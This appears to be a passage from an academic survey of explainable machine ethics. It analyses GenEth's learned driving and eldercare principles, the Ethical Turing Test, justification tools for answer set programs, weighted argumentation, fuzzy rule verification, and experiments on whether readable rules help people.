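Four more cases bring in duties to keep within the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm to people. In case 3, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the car should not interfere. It should take control in the other three. In case 4, there is a bale of hay ahead and the driver starts to brake, with a vehicle so close behind that sudden braking would cause a crash. In case 5, the driver is far above the speed limit for no apparent reason. In case 6, someone is in front of the car and the driver has not begun to brake. From all six cases, GenEth learned five clauses:

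| Clause | One action is preferable to another if | Training cases that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Δlane ≥ 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Δcollision ≥ 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Δharm ≥ 1 | 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | Δspeed ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ −1 | 5 |
| 5 | Δlane, Δautonomy, Δspeed and Δharm are all ≥ −1 | 1 |

A higher value always means that a duty is better satisfied, so a positive harm differential means that the first action prevents more harm. In Anderson and Anderson's informal summary of the principle, staying in lane is important, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

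### The clause and the cases behind it

Suppose the car takes control because a distracted driver is about to hit a cyclist. The first layer of its explanation is that taking control prevents more harm (clause 3). The second layer is the set of agreed cases that support the clause, including case 6, where someone was in front of the car and the driver had not braked. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) propose using such cases to justify the action by analogy.

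The clause only explains the verdict, but the agreed cases partly justify it by giving the driver a reason to accept the clause. They also let her challenge the verdict by pointing to a difference between her situation and case 6, whereas the shop assistant's line about a missing certificate gave no basis for a challenge.

GenEth displays a graph that links each case to its features, its duties and the clause it satisfies. These links need checking, because Anderson and Anderson's description of the graph assigns case 1 to the fourth clause and case 5 to the fifth, but the arithmetic works only if the two are swapped.

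The Andersons use these explanations mainly in the care of old people. They imagine a robot, EthEl, doing the rounds in an assisted living facility. A resident who is busy talking puts off his medication, and EthEl accepts this because his autonomy outweighs a small loss of comfort. Later a doctor indicates that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without it. When the resident ignores a second reminder, EthEl tells a nurse. Anderson and Anderson ran an early prototype on Nao, a commercial humanoid robot. The prototype calculated the duty scores from facts that an overseer had entered, such as how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours the harm would take to develop. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) later presented simulated and physical versions.

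*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a principle for this later robot with seven duties and ten clauses. In the paper's example, a patient has refused medication after a reminder. The robot has six options, including warning him that it will notify an overseer, notifying the overseer at once and recharging its battery. It chooses the warning. It can explain that it warned him instead of recharging because preventing some harm to him was more important than keeping the battery ready, even though the warning slightly violated his autonomy.

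The clause behind this explanation sets no limit on the loss of autonomy, so it could also favour an action that overrode the patient's wishes far more seriously. A patient told only that the violation was slight would not learn this.

Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that the existing robot could not explain its actions, because much of its knowledge was only implicit. Their method supplies the explanation by clause, but they had not yet formalised the link from the principle to the cases behind it. In 2018, an ethicist using GenEth could therefore see both the clause and the agreed cases, while the patient could not get the cases from the robot. Neither covers the scores, which the robot works out with a decision tree, a branching series of questions about its situation. A program learned the tree from examples that the project's ethicist had supplied. If the tree gave too low a score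 to the patient's loss of autonomy, the clause and the cases would not reveal the mistake.

### When two cases contradict each other

The learner that Wang and colleagues built settles conflicting verdicts by counting, whereas GenEth prompts the ethicist for a reason. Two cases with the same features to the same degrees cannot have opposite verdicts, so if both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in a way that nobody has recorded. The ethicist can add a feature that only one case has, or widen the range of degrees so that one case can have more of a feature than the other.

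In driving case 5, for example, the driver is speeding for no reason. With only the first three duties, this case would be (0, 0, −2), the same as the negative example from case 1, so no principle could fit both. Once the ethicist adds the duty to keep within the speed limit, case 5 becomes (0, 0, −2, 4) and the contradiction disappears. The driver in the hospital case is speeding too, but the car should leave him alone. Two differences in the scores could explain this, since he is speeding less and stopping him could harm the passenger.

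GenEth comes closest to producing a justification here. Ethicists often feel that two cases differ before they can explain how, and the program requires them to state the difference in terms that others can examine. However, it cannot distinguish a good difference from a bad one, so an ethicist could remove the same contradiction by adding a duty that depended on the colour of the car.

### Two actions that each beat the other

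The five clauses fit all six driving cases, but they give strange results elsewhere. The following calculation does not appear in the Andersons' papers, though anyone can repeat it from the table. Suppose a person steps into the road. Action A stays in lane and hits him. Action B crosses the line and misses him. The actions are otherwise equal, and the collision duty scores 0 for both, as it does in case 6. A keeps its lane better by two degrees, while B prevents more harm by four. With the duties in the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm, the calculation runs:

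- A against B is (0, 2, 0, 0, −4). Clause 1 requires only a lane differential of at least 1, so A is preferable to B.
- B against A is (0, −2, 0, 0, 4). Clause 3 requires only a harm differential of at least 1, so B is preferable to A.

Neither clause mentions autonomy, so the result would be the same if one action respected the driver's autonomy more.

Liao and colleagues say that when each action is preferable under a different clause, neither is ethically preferable and the principle provides no ethical justification for choosing between them. On this reading, the actions are tied and the principle does not contradict itself. The tie does not protect the pedestrian, however, because Anderson and Anderson let a system choose any of the tied actions.

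Some ties occur without any conflict between duties. For example, two actions may be identical except that one prevents one degree less harm, which gives (0, 0, 0, 0, −1). The worse action passes clause 5, which allows a shortfall of one degree, and the better action passes clause 3. The principle therefore treats them as equal, although the worse one has no advantage on any duty.

This also disturbs the ranking. If three actions prevent 0, 1 and 2 degrees of harm and are otherwise the same, the second ties with both of the others, but the third beats the first. Anderson and Anderson intend a principle to sort actions into groups of equal merit, and this one does not always do so. Fixed weights would avoid both problems, since each action would have a single total. The Andersons gave up that guarantee when they chose the more flexible clauses.

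The Andersons write that the principle comes from relatively few cases, that its verdicts on untested cases are provisional, and that more cases would probably refine it. In the 2006 paper, Anderson and colleagues explain that the program treats a clause as correct for the cases it covers until somebody finds a counterexample, and then modifies the clause.

If ethicists added the pedestrian case and chose B, the smallest repair would add the condition Δharm ≥ −3 to clause 1. A would then fail, but an otherwise identical pair with a harm differential of −3 would still tie, and fixing that tie would take another case. The reply is therefore reasonable for a research project, but it depends on somebody finding the bad pairs before a car encounters them. Finding them is easy because the principle is explicit. The ranges in the driving example allow only 18,225 combinations of differentials, so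 a computer could list every tie almost instantly for an ethicist to review.

The agreed cases would also reveal the problem. Case 2, which supports clause 1, is about a driver drifting about with nothing ahead, while case 6, which supports clause 3, is about a person in front of the car. Anyone can see that case 6 is more like the pedestrian's situation. GenEth cannot use this resemblance to break the tie, because it applies only the clauses, but the resemblance is a strong reason to show people both layers of the explanation.

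### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson tested their principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. It is a variant of Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, which avoided the dispute over what intelligence is. An ethicist and the machine face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's.

Five ethicists took part, including the project's own. They answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, deciding whether to press a patient who has refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60 per cent of the questions were cases from which GenEth had learned its principles. The driving questions, for example, were the six training cases plus two new ones. In one, the driver was mildly exceeding the speed limit, and in the other, the driver was alone and had started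 to brake for a bale of hay.

The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or about 88 per cent. The project's ethicist agreed every time, and the other four disagreed on three, three, four and seven questions. All five agreed with the program on 17 of the 28 questions, and a majority did on the other 11. Anderson and Anderson describe the refused-treatment questions as the most contested and the consensus in the other three domains as particularly clear.

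Without the project's ethicist, the agreement falls to 95 of 112, or about 85 per cent, which is still far better than guessing between two actions. But more than half of the questions came from training cases, which GenEth's principles fit by design, so these questions in effect tested whether other ethicists shared the verdicts the program had learned from. This was worth testing because the method depends on that consensus. The other 11 questions were new, and they give only a little evidence about how the principles handle unfamiliar cases.

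The test provides even less evidence about the reasons, because the ethicists only chose actions. In the hospital case, GenEth's principle already gave the right verdict after three cases, which was to leave the driver alone, because this respected his autonomy and was no worse for staying in the lane. After six cases it gave the same verdict, but now because interfering would do more harm. An ethicist's answer would have matched the program's both times, but the test would not show whether she accepted both reasons, only one, or neither.

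Moor's proposed test would have assessed the program by its justifications. The Andersons could have come closer to this by showing the ethicists the deciding clause and its cases and asking whether these were good reasons. They suggest instead that rewording the questions to bring out the ethically relevant features would improve the result. It probably would, but it would also point the ethicists to those features, when part of the test's purpose should be to check whether GenEth has the right ones.

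### Leaving disagreements to people

Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, they add that it would be unwise to permit autonomous systems in a domain where no consensus can be reached. They don't expect this to rule out much. They think ethics looks more divided than it is because people discuss the hard questions and not the settled ones. They also think we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other.

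The rule helps accountability because it leaves disputed decisions to people, who can answer for them. This is one reason MedEthEx was an adviser, and Anderson and colleagues wanted such a program to pass difficult decisions to its user.

It is harder to say how much agreement is enough. In the Ethical Turing Test, the Andersons count a majority as a consensus. If they required unanimity, the machine could not decide 11 of the 28 dilemmas. The ethicists disagreed most in the domain that MedEthEx had covered. In 2006, Anderson and colleagues had chosen medicine partly because biomedical ethicists agree more than others in applied ethics. By 2014, Anderson and Anderson were saying that people were less likely to give the same dilemma to a machine because it was so ethically sensitive. This change of mind is sensible, but it shows that researchers cannot reliably tell in advance where ethicists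 will agree.

In some situations a machine cannot avoid deciding. If the car hands a disputed case back to the driver, it has in effect chosen not to take control, which is one of the two actions in dispute. Somebody has to choose that default beforehand, and ethicists who favour taking control will object to it. Handing disputed cases back works much better for a medical adviser, since a doctor usually has time to think.

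The machine also has to detect when a case falls outside the area of agreement, and GenEth's principle does not indicate when this happens. Its clauses apply to untested cases in the same way as to agreed ones. Ethicists would probably agree about the pedestrian at once, yet the principle produces a tie. Anderson and Anderson mention possibly attaching a degree of certainty to each clause, perhaps based on the size of the majority behind its cases. This would help with clauses derived from disputed cases, but clause 1 would still look certain if every ethicist agreed about the drifting driver.

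Chen, Arkin and colleagues argue in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction* that people do not agree on a correct moral theory to guide human behaviour, let alone that of robots, so their robot draws on cases from several ethical frameworks. The Andersons can reply that they need agreement only about cases, which people with very different theories often reach.

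Even so, agreement among ethicists is only evidence that a verdict is right, and it gives the people affected no say. The resident whom EthEl reports to a nurse might accept that ethicists know more about ethics than he does but still want to know whether any of them had asked people in care homes. Anderson and Anderson say that a system's users could trace the origin of each case, so he might at least find out whose judgment to dispute, but they do not say who would have to answer him.

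## Formal analysis: what a logical derivation guarantees

An agent that gives reasons must identify which parts of its computation produced the verdict. GenEth does this by finding the clause that an action satisfies. The shop agent doesn't, because Dyoub and colleagues treat the whole answer set as the explanation. An answer set can include irrelevant facts, such as the product's price of ten euros, and an employee who mistook the price for a reason might lower it needlessly.

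Logicians have built tools that extract reasons from ASP programs, and have proved that some of these tools do so correctly. They often call the extracted reasons a "justification". *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) surveys the tools and treats a justification as a type of explanation. The tools do not check whether a rule is a good one, so a justification in this technical sense may not actually justify the program's conclusion.

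### Derivation trees

The obvious remedy for the stray price is to trace the verdict back through the rules. If a1 stands for the slimming answer, the trace looks like this:

```
unethical(a1)
 ├─ answer(a1)                      recorded fact
 ├─ claim(a1)                       recorded fact
 └─ not verifiedcertificate(a1)     nothing establishes a certificate
```

The price drops out because no rule on the path to the verdict mentions it.

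Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, produce such trees with a system called s(CASP). Most ASP solvers compute complete answer sets, but s(CASP) starts from a question, such as whether a1 is unethical, finds a rule with that conclusion and tries to establish each of the rule's conditions in turn. For a condition of the form "not X", it works out from the program what would make X fail and tries to establish that. The tree therefore contains only what is needed to answer the question.

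One test of s(CASP) used a program that advises doctors on chronic heart failure and encodes nearly 80 pages of rules. For one patient, the program recommends ACE inhibitors, which are common heart drugs, and it can print the reasons as an indented list in English. The list includes the stage of the patient's disease, a measurement of how well the heart pumps, and the dangers for which the program found no evidence, such as pregnancy. The question has 1,024 answer sets because each set can include or leave out treatments that are irrelevant to it. A rival tool, xclingo, worked through all of them and took nearly two minutes, while s(CASP) needed about a third of a second.

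*A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz, 2020) presents xclingo, which lets programmers attach their own wording to rules and assembles that wording into a tree. The trees leave out the "not" conditions, so in the heart-failure example the tree shows the stage and the measurement but none of the dangers that the program ruled out.

Because of this omission, xclingo would trace the "unethical" verdict from the shop assistant's hand-written rule to only two facts, that the text is an answer and that it makes a claim. Both are also true of the version with a certificate, which is acceptable. The learned rule replaces the "not" condition with a separate predicate, *notverifiedcertificate*, so its explanation would include the missing certificate. The two rules give the same verdict on the slimming answer, but xclingo's explanation would be useful only for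 the learned rule.

*Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (2023), a later paper on the method behind xclingo's second version, proves that the tool's output matches the possible explanations of an answer set one to one, so none are missing or invented. The proof uses a definition of "explanation" that ignores "not" conditions. *Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (2023) describes another tool, xASP2, which shows the statements that had to be assumed false and keeps their number as small as it can.

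### Correct trees for bad or arbitrary verdicts

A correct derivation tree guarantees that the verdict follows from the rules, the recorded facts and whatever the program treats as false. This is useful because nobody can add a hidden consideration between the facts and the verdict, and a critic knows that any fault must lie in a rule, a fact or an assumption.

Arias and colleagues give an example, adapted from earlier work, that contains such a fault. Peter is a short-sighted student who likes sports and is afraid to touch his eyes. The program recommends intraocular lenses, which a surgeon places inside the eye. According to the tree, glasses are impractical for Peter, contact lenses would mean touching his eyes, and he cannot afford laser surgery. Every step follows from the rules, but the rule for intraocular lenses has no condition about money, although the operation usually costs at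 least as much as laser surgery. This is a toy program meant only to illustrate the method. Still, a tree cannot show a condition that nobody wrote, so a reader has to know something about eye surgery to notice the gap.

A tree can also fail to show that an outcome was arbitrary. Eiter and colleagues give an example program based on the Bremen town musicians. Under its rules, the manager sells any old donkey that does not become a musician, and any donkey he keeps becomes one. For one 25-year-old donkey, the program has two answer sets, one in which it is sold and one in which it is a musician. If the solver returns the first, xclingo's explanation is that the donkey is sold because it is old. xASP2's explanation also includes the assumption that the donkey is not a musician. Both explanations are correct, but the rules support the other outcome equally well.

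This hardly matters for a donkey, but it would matter if the program chose which of two patients got a hospital bed. The patient who was refused could receive a correct derivation of that outcome, even though the real reason was that the solver happened to output that answer set first. Eiter and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern one answer set, from global ones, which concern the program's general behaviour. The patient would need a global explanation to discover that the rules did not determine who got the bed.

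### Enough for the verdict, or needed for it

Peter's program had two grounds for ruling out laser surgery, and s(CASP) printed only one because one was enough. Stopping at one saves time and shortens the tree, but it can mislead someone who wants to change the verdict.

A set of conditions is sufficient if the verdict follows from it, and minimal if it stops being sufficient once we remove any member. A condition is necessary if the verdict would disappear without it. When only one rule can produce a verdict, every member of the minimal set is also necessary. With two rules, this changes. Besides the certificate rule, the shop agent has a hand-written rule about incorrect information:

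`unethical(V) ← not correct(V), answer(V).`

In the slimming example, no fact records that the answer is correct. If the agent applied both rules, there would be two minimal sufficient sets:

- The text is an answer, it makes a claim, and there is no certificate on record.
- The text is an answer, and nothing on record establishes that it is correct.

"The text is an answer" is the only condition in both sets, so it is the only necessary condition, but knowing this isn't useful. An employee who saw only the first set and supplied a certificate would get the verdict "unethical" again. To reverse the verdict, she has to make at least one condition in every sufficient set false, which here means she must address correctness as well as the certificate. She therefore needs to see all the sets, whereas a doctor who only wants to know whether a recommendation has good support may need just one.

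The sets have to include absent facts, because in ASP a new fact can remove a conclusion. Under the certificate rule, "it is an answer" and "it makes a claim" are enough to conclude "unethical" only if no certificate has been entered.

UCOREXPLAIN, another tool in the survey by Eiter and colleagues, looks for small sets of rules that are enough to produce a verdict. To find them, it adds a rule that forbids the verdict and searches for a set of the program's own rules that contradicts the ban. When several sets qualify, the tool follows an order of preference that the user specifies, so whoever configures it can influence which of several true reasons people see.

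### Why this and not that?

Eiter and colleagues cite Tim Miller's argument that a plain "why?" is a poor request for an explanation, and that we should treat such questions as contrastive ("why this and not that?"). An employee who asks why her answer is unethical probably wants to know how it differs from an acceptable one.

In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) define this kind of question formally. To explain why P holds but Q does not, their method computes causes for both and compares them. Dyoub and colleagues' two versions of the slimming answer show the benefit. They make the same claim and give the same price, and differ only in that the second mentions a verified certificate, so that mention is the whole contrastive explanation. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) likewise finds, in an example about whether a web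 shop is acting in bad faith, that contrastive explanations are smaller than full ones and fit the question better.

Contrasts also help people check for unequal treatment. If a program always has exactly one answer set, two cases with the same recorded facts must get the same verdict. So if a shop gets a worse verdict than its competitor, the recorded facts must differ, and the shop can demand to know how. Human managers can't guarantee that such a difference exists.

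The program can explain why it did one thing rather than another only if its rules can express both. Carla, who asked the care robot to fetch fellow resident Dave's insulin, might want to know why it refused instead of asking him whether he minded. The robot has no rule about asking Dave, so it has nothing to compare with its refusal. Carla's question would still be useful to a developer, because it reveals an option missing from the program.

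### When two principles conflict

In the systems described so far, explanations mostly cover the side that won. In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025), Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues try to lay out both sides of a dilemma and leave the decision to a person. Their example is a care robot whose patient refuses medication.

In assumption-based argumentation, some statements are assumptions that an argument may defeat. Here the assumptions are two principles, respect for autonomy and beneficence (acting for the patient's good). Each assumption has a contrary, and an argument attacks an assumption by deriving its contrary. The attacks arise in two steps:

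- If the robot acts beneficently and the patient is at risk, it gives the medication. Giving medication to a patient who refuses it is contrary to autonomy.
- If the robot respects autonomy and the patient refuses, it does not give the medication. Withholding it from a patient at risk is contrary to beneficence.

A stable extension is a set of assumptions that does not attack itself and attacks every assumption outside it. This dilemma has two stable extensions, one for each principle. If the patient does not refuse, the only stable extension contains both principles, and the robot gives the medication without a conflict.

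Baldi and colleagues then add weights to the facts. The risk of harm gets 7 out of 10 and the patient's reluctance gets 9. An argument is as strong as the weakest fact it uses, so both attacks have a weight of 7. A user can choose to ignore attacks up to a certain weight, which they call an inconsistency budget. With a budget of 7, a third extension appears:

| Principles kept | Action supported | Weight of the action | Cost of ignored attacks |
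|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Give the medication | 7 | 0 |
| Autonomy | Do not give it | 9 | 0 |
| Both | Give it and do not give it | 7 and 9 | 7 |

Nobody can carry out the third option, but it shows how serious the conflict is. Baldi and colleagues conclude from the two action weights that the system weakly recommends not giving the medication, and that a human operator could override the recommendation.

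The best part of the method is that it shows the conflict. In Ross's theory the losing duty keeps some of its force, and here the user can see the losing principle, the action it supports and the facts behind it. The recommendation is much less convincing. Baldi and colleagues deliberately give weights only to facts about the situation, not to the principles. But when they compare a 9 for reluctance with a 7 for risk, they treat a degree of one as equal to a degree of the other, which in effect weights the principles equally. If the same patient refused more calmly and scored 6, the comparison would favour giving the medication, even though a calm refusal is usually no worse as evidence of what someone really wants.

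The patient in the example also has reduced mental capacity. This raises the estimated risk but does not lower the weight of the refusal, which measures the patient's reluctance rather than autonomy. MedEthEx would probably have challenged such a refusal because of the patient's reduced capacity. The paper introduces the dilemma as a choice between trying to persuade the patient and respecting the refusal, but the logic program contains only "give" and "do not give", omitting persuasion, the option most nurses would try first.

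### Checking a whole set of rules

A regulator would want to find faults before the robot works with patients. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) proposes a way to do this for rules that base an action on the risk of harm. The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the illness is severe" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1.

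Their case is again a patient who refuses medication. The program rates the severity of the illness as low, medium or high and the patient's mental condition as good, average or bad. Nine rules assign a level of risk to the nine combinations. Under three more rules, the robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium and tries again now if it is high.

Dyoub and Lisi convert the rules into a fuzzy Petri net, a diagram in which circles stand for conditions and bars stand for rules. A marker in a circle means that its condition holds, and a rule can pass markers on to its conclusion when all its conditions hold. By charting every state that the net can reach, they check for four structural errors:

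- a missing rule, which leaves another rule with a condition that nothing can establish or a conclusion that leads nowhere
- rules that lead to contradictory conclusions
- rules that depend on one another in a circle
- redundant rules

They find none of these errors, so the rules pass verification. They then compare the rules with a reference model that domain experts are supposed to provide, a step they call validation. The reference model also includes the long-term consequences of refusing the medication, which the verified rules leave out. This omission is serious because someone who skips a tablet for high blood pressure may be in little danger that day but at risk of a stroke years later. The robot would accept the refusal under the verified rules but try again later under the reference model.

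After adding the missing factor and rules, Dyoub and Lisi run two numerical tests. The truth value of a rule's conclusion is that of its least true condition, multiplied by the designers' confidence in the rule. In the first test, severe illness has a truth value of 0.9, poor mental condition has 0.8, and confidence in the rule is 0.9. High risk therefore has a truth value of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, just above the reference value of 0.70. In the second test, the action "try again later" reaches only 0.64 and fails. Strictly, their formula also requires multiplying by 0.8, the confidence in the second rule, which would lower the result to 0.51.

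The structural check is useful, especially for rule sets too large to survey by eye. But it doesn't involve the experts' moral views, and the validation is only as good as the experts behind the reference model. These rules lead to "try again now" for a severely ill patient in a poor mental state, whereas the weighted arguments slightly favoured not giving the medication to a patient with much the same description. Dyoub and Lisi co-wrote both papers. Each result follows from its own rules, so logic alone can't determine which set of rules a hospital should adopt.

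A check of this kind also covers only the rules that exist when somebody runs it. Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, points out that if an agent learns new rules later, repeating the full check each time can be difficult or even impossible. She proposes that such agents also monitor themselves while they run and take countermeasures when they violate a specified property, which somebody still has to specify.

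### Missing facts

Because of negation as failure, the derivation is the same whether the product has no certificate or a clerk has left the certificate in a drawer, so the employee cannot tell from the derivation which is the case.

The wording of an explanation can show whether a negative condition holds because of a known fact or only because evidence is missing. By default, s(CASP) translates a "not" condition as "there is no evidence that" and reserves "it is not the case that" for an explicit negative fact. The heart-failure program therefore prints that there is no evidence that the patient is pregnant or planning to be. A doctor who reads this knows what to ask, but might not ask if the program printed that the patient was not pregnant.

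This advantage is easy to lose. Arias and colleagues let programmers replace the stock phrases. In one of their examples, about whether Bob goes to the opera, the replacement changes "there is no evidence that" Bob is at home to a plain statement that he does not stay at home. Dyoub and colleagues lose the distinction in the program itself, because their rule turns an unrecorded certificate into an explicit negative fact.

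The rule about correctness has a similar problem. It classifies an answer as unethical unless someone has recorded that the answer is correct, so a true statement of the shop's opening hours would count as unethical until someone confirmed it. The intended rule was presumably that giving false information is unethical.

Treating the unknown as false also puts the burden of proof on someone, and whether that is fair depends on the case. It seems reasonable to make a seller produce evidence for a health claim. Peter's program treats a student as short of money unless it can establish that his parents are rich, which is more like a stereotype than a burden of proof. A designer can avoid the problem by making a rule apply only after someone has checked and explicitly entered the negative fact. The rule would then give no verdict on unchecked cases, and the company would have to pay someone to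 check them.

### Labels

The certificate rule applies to an answer only if `claim(a1)` is among the facts. The sentence "You'll feel lighter within a week" could be a claim about weight loss or just a pleasantry. The agent correctly derives "unethical" if the translation records a claim, and correctly derives nothing against the sentence if it doesn't. Whoever or whatever makes that choice before the derivation begins, whether a person, a parser or a language model, therefore determines the verdict.

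Fuzzy rules let us see exactly how much a label can depend on a small decision. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) describes a care robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. The robot should open them if she is dressed or highly distressed, and otherwise leave them closed. The program estimates her distress from her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature.

In Assadi and Inverardi's example, the user's distress score is 0.635. They set the cutoff for "highly distressed" at 0.6, so the robot would open the curtains even though she is undressed. They chose 0.6 because the region for high distress dominates above that point in their diagram of overlapping curves. The program's typical scores for medium and high distress are 0.5 and 0.8, so someone else might reasonably have put the cutoff halfway between them, at 0.65, and the curtains would have stayed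 closed. A printed reason that she was highly distressed would be faithful to the computation, but it would hide the choice of cutoff, which was the decision that mattered most. Her score might also be high because she had a fever.

The program handles "dressed" better than distress, because no one asked the user about the cutoff for distress. For "dressed", she assigns values to types of clothing and chooses the threshold herself. If a shirt counts for 0.4, trousers count for 0.5 and the threshold is 0.8, she counts as dressed when she wears both but not when she wears only one. If she regrets her settings, she can change them.

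When a label decides the verdict, the explanation should therefore include the score, the cutoff and who set it. This would make the explanation longer, but it would give the user something to dispute.

### Rival rules

A rule can also fit every training case and still be wrong. All five answers in the certificate run concerned "healthy" ways to lose weight or remove hair. The program learned from them that uncertified claims are unethical. The narrower rule that uncertified health claims are unethical fits the answers equally well. But only the learned rule would classify an advertisement as unethical for claiming, without a certificate, that a perfume makes its wearer irresistible.

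We can count how much the cases left open. If every answer either makes a claim or does not, either has a certificate or does not, and either concerns health or does not, there are eight kinds of answer:

| | Concerns health | Does not concern health |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, no certificate | Unethical | No training case |
| Claim, certificate | Not unethical | No training case |
| No claim, certificate | Not unethical | No training case |
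| No claim, no certificate | Not unethical | No training case |

The trainer covered every cell in the first column but none in the second. Each of the four empty cells could hold either verdict, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to complete the table, and each fits all the training cases. One of them condemns every answer about anything except health.

The learner could not have learned the narrower rule, because its list of permitted conditions did not include health. Even if the researchers had included it, ILED would still have learned the broader rule, because it drops as many conditions as it can without getting a case wrong, and dropping "concerns health" would cause no errors.

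Preferring short rules is reasonable in practice, because people can read and check them more easily and a rule with many conditions may fit a few cases by accident. But the length of a rule depends on the vocabulary. If the permitted conditions had been "makes a health claim" and "makes a beauty claim", with no single predicate for claims in general, the rule about health claims would have been the shortest fit, and a rule against both kinds would have required a second line. The same five verdicts and the same preference for brevity would then have produced a rule that allowed the perfume advertisement. Whether it is right to advertise perfume in this way doesn't depend on a programmer's choice of predicates.

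Someone might instead defend the broader rule on moral grounds, because it treats all claims alike and anyone who wants an exception for perfume should have to give a reason for it. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since the broader rule also forbids more, and prohibitions need reasons too. The learner did not use this argument.

### What more cases and expert review can repair

One more case would settle the disagreement about perfume. If the trainer marks the advertisement unethical, the rule about health claims no longer fits. If the trainer accepts it and health is a permitted condition, the learner can add that condition. But under the original list of conditions, the accepted advertisement would have the same recorded facts as the first training case and the opposite verdict, so no rule could fit both. GenEth would then prompt an ethicist for the missing feature, whereas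 ILED would fail.

Labelling cases cannot settle everything in this way, because each new yes-or-no feature doubles the number of kinds of answer. Ten features give 1,024 kinds, and no trainer will label them all. Somebody has to judge which features matter, and experts can help by stating the rule's purpose as well as giving more verdicts. If the purpose is to protect buyers who cannot check a claim themselves, the rule should cover a water filter as well as a slimming product, and it should probably exempt a perfume whose effect buyers can judge. Neither of the rival rules does this. The experts would have to add a condition for whether the buyer can check the claim, and someone would then have to label every answer for that condition.

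Dyoub and colleagues want ethicists to approve learned rules by consensus. Reviewers who see only the rule "uncertified claims are unethical" may well approve it, because it sounds sensible and they are probably thinking of slimming products. They would judge the rule better if they also saw cases on which the surviving rules disagree. A computer can find these easily when the list of conditions is short. It would find cases like the perfume advertisement, but only if someone had included health in the list.

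Reviewers can also set cutoffs and decide when the program may treat a missing fact as false, but they cannot supply facts that clerks later leave out of the record. If a clerk forgets to enter an employee's certificate, the employee needs someone who can correct the record and withdraw the verdict.

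## Experiments on people: do readable rules help users judge a verdict?

In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub and colleagues describe logic rules as "easily comprehensible by humans" and give this as one of the main reasons for building ethical machines with logic programming. They also use "explainability", "interpretability" and "comprehensibility" interchangeably. Other researchers have run experiments relevant to this claim, mostly with systems unrelated to ethics.

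An explanation may help a person understand the rule and predict what the program will do next. It may also help her notice when the program is wrong, or it may just make her trust the program more and follow its recommendations. One of these effects can occur without the others. After its first training case, the shop agent's rule was that every answer is unethical. An employee could easily understand that rule, predict every verdict, and see that the rule was absurd. She would understand the later rule about uncertified claims just as easily, but she might still trust it when it labeled a perfume advertisement unethical.

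### Michie's criteria and the grandparent test

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules. The ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach its hypothesis to a person, who must then perform better than someone who has only studied the training data. An ILP program can meet the strong criterion by printing its rules, but checking whether it meets the ultra-strong one requires testing people.

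In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) ran such a test and described it as the first demonstration that a program had met Michie's ultra-strong criterion. They defined comprehensibility by analogy with children's reading tests at school. People study a program briefly, then use it from memory to classify new material. The program's comprehensibility is their average accuracy.

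The participants were 43 cognitive science students who knew some logic and Prolog, a logic programming language. The researchers invented a chemistry with the same structure as a family tree, in which the relation "exothermic" corresponded to "grandparent". An ILP system, Metagol, learned rules for this relation from a few positive and negative examples. Twenty-two students first tried to find the rules themselves from the same examples. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and only one was correct.

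Without that student, the group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about the relation. They then saw Metagol's rules and averaged 5.24 on a second test. Practice might explain part of this improvement, but the other 21 students saw the rules without taking the first test and still averaged 4.33.

This is good evidence that a learned rule can teach people something they could not work out from the examples. But the test counted an answer as correct if it followed from the rule, so a high score showed only that a student could reproduce the program's answers. If the researchers had used the shop agent's first rule, anyone who marked every answer as unethical would have got full marks. This didn't matter in the chemistry experiment, because the researchers had invented the relation and knew that the rule was right. Muggleton and colleagues note that people will benefit only when the machine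 learning is effective.

The students' training also limits the result, since few customers or shop employees know Prolog. When they published, Muggleton and colleagues were running another experiment, with the rules translated into ordinary language for people with no background in logic or programming.

### Familiar names

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 78 students who knew some Prolog answered seven questions about each of four family relations. The programs gave each relation the neutral name *p*, and the students also had to say what *p* meant. Some versions used "mother" and "father" in the conditions, and others used meaningless symbols instead. The familiar words made the programs easier to understand.

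Students who correctly identified a relation also scored higher on questions about it. The hardest relation was "ancestor", whose definition refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor). The 32 students who recognised it averaged 5.75 out of 7, while the 39 who gave it a wrong name averaged 3.08. Muggleton and colleagues point out that the causation could be reversed, because students who were better at working through the program may have found the relation easier to name.

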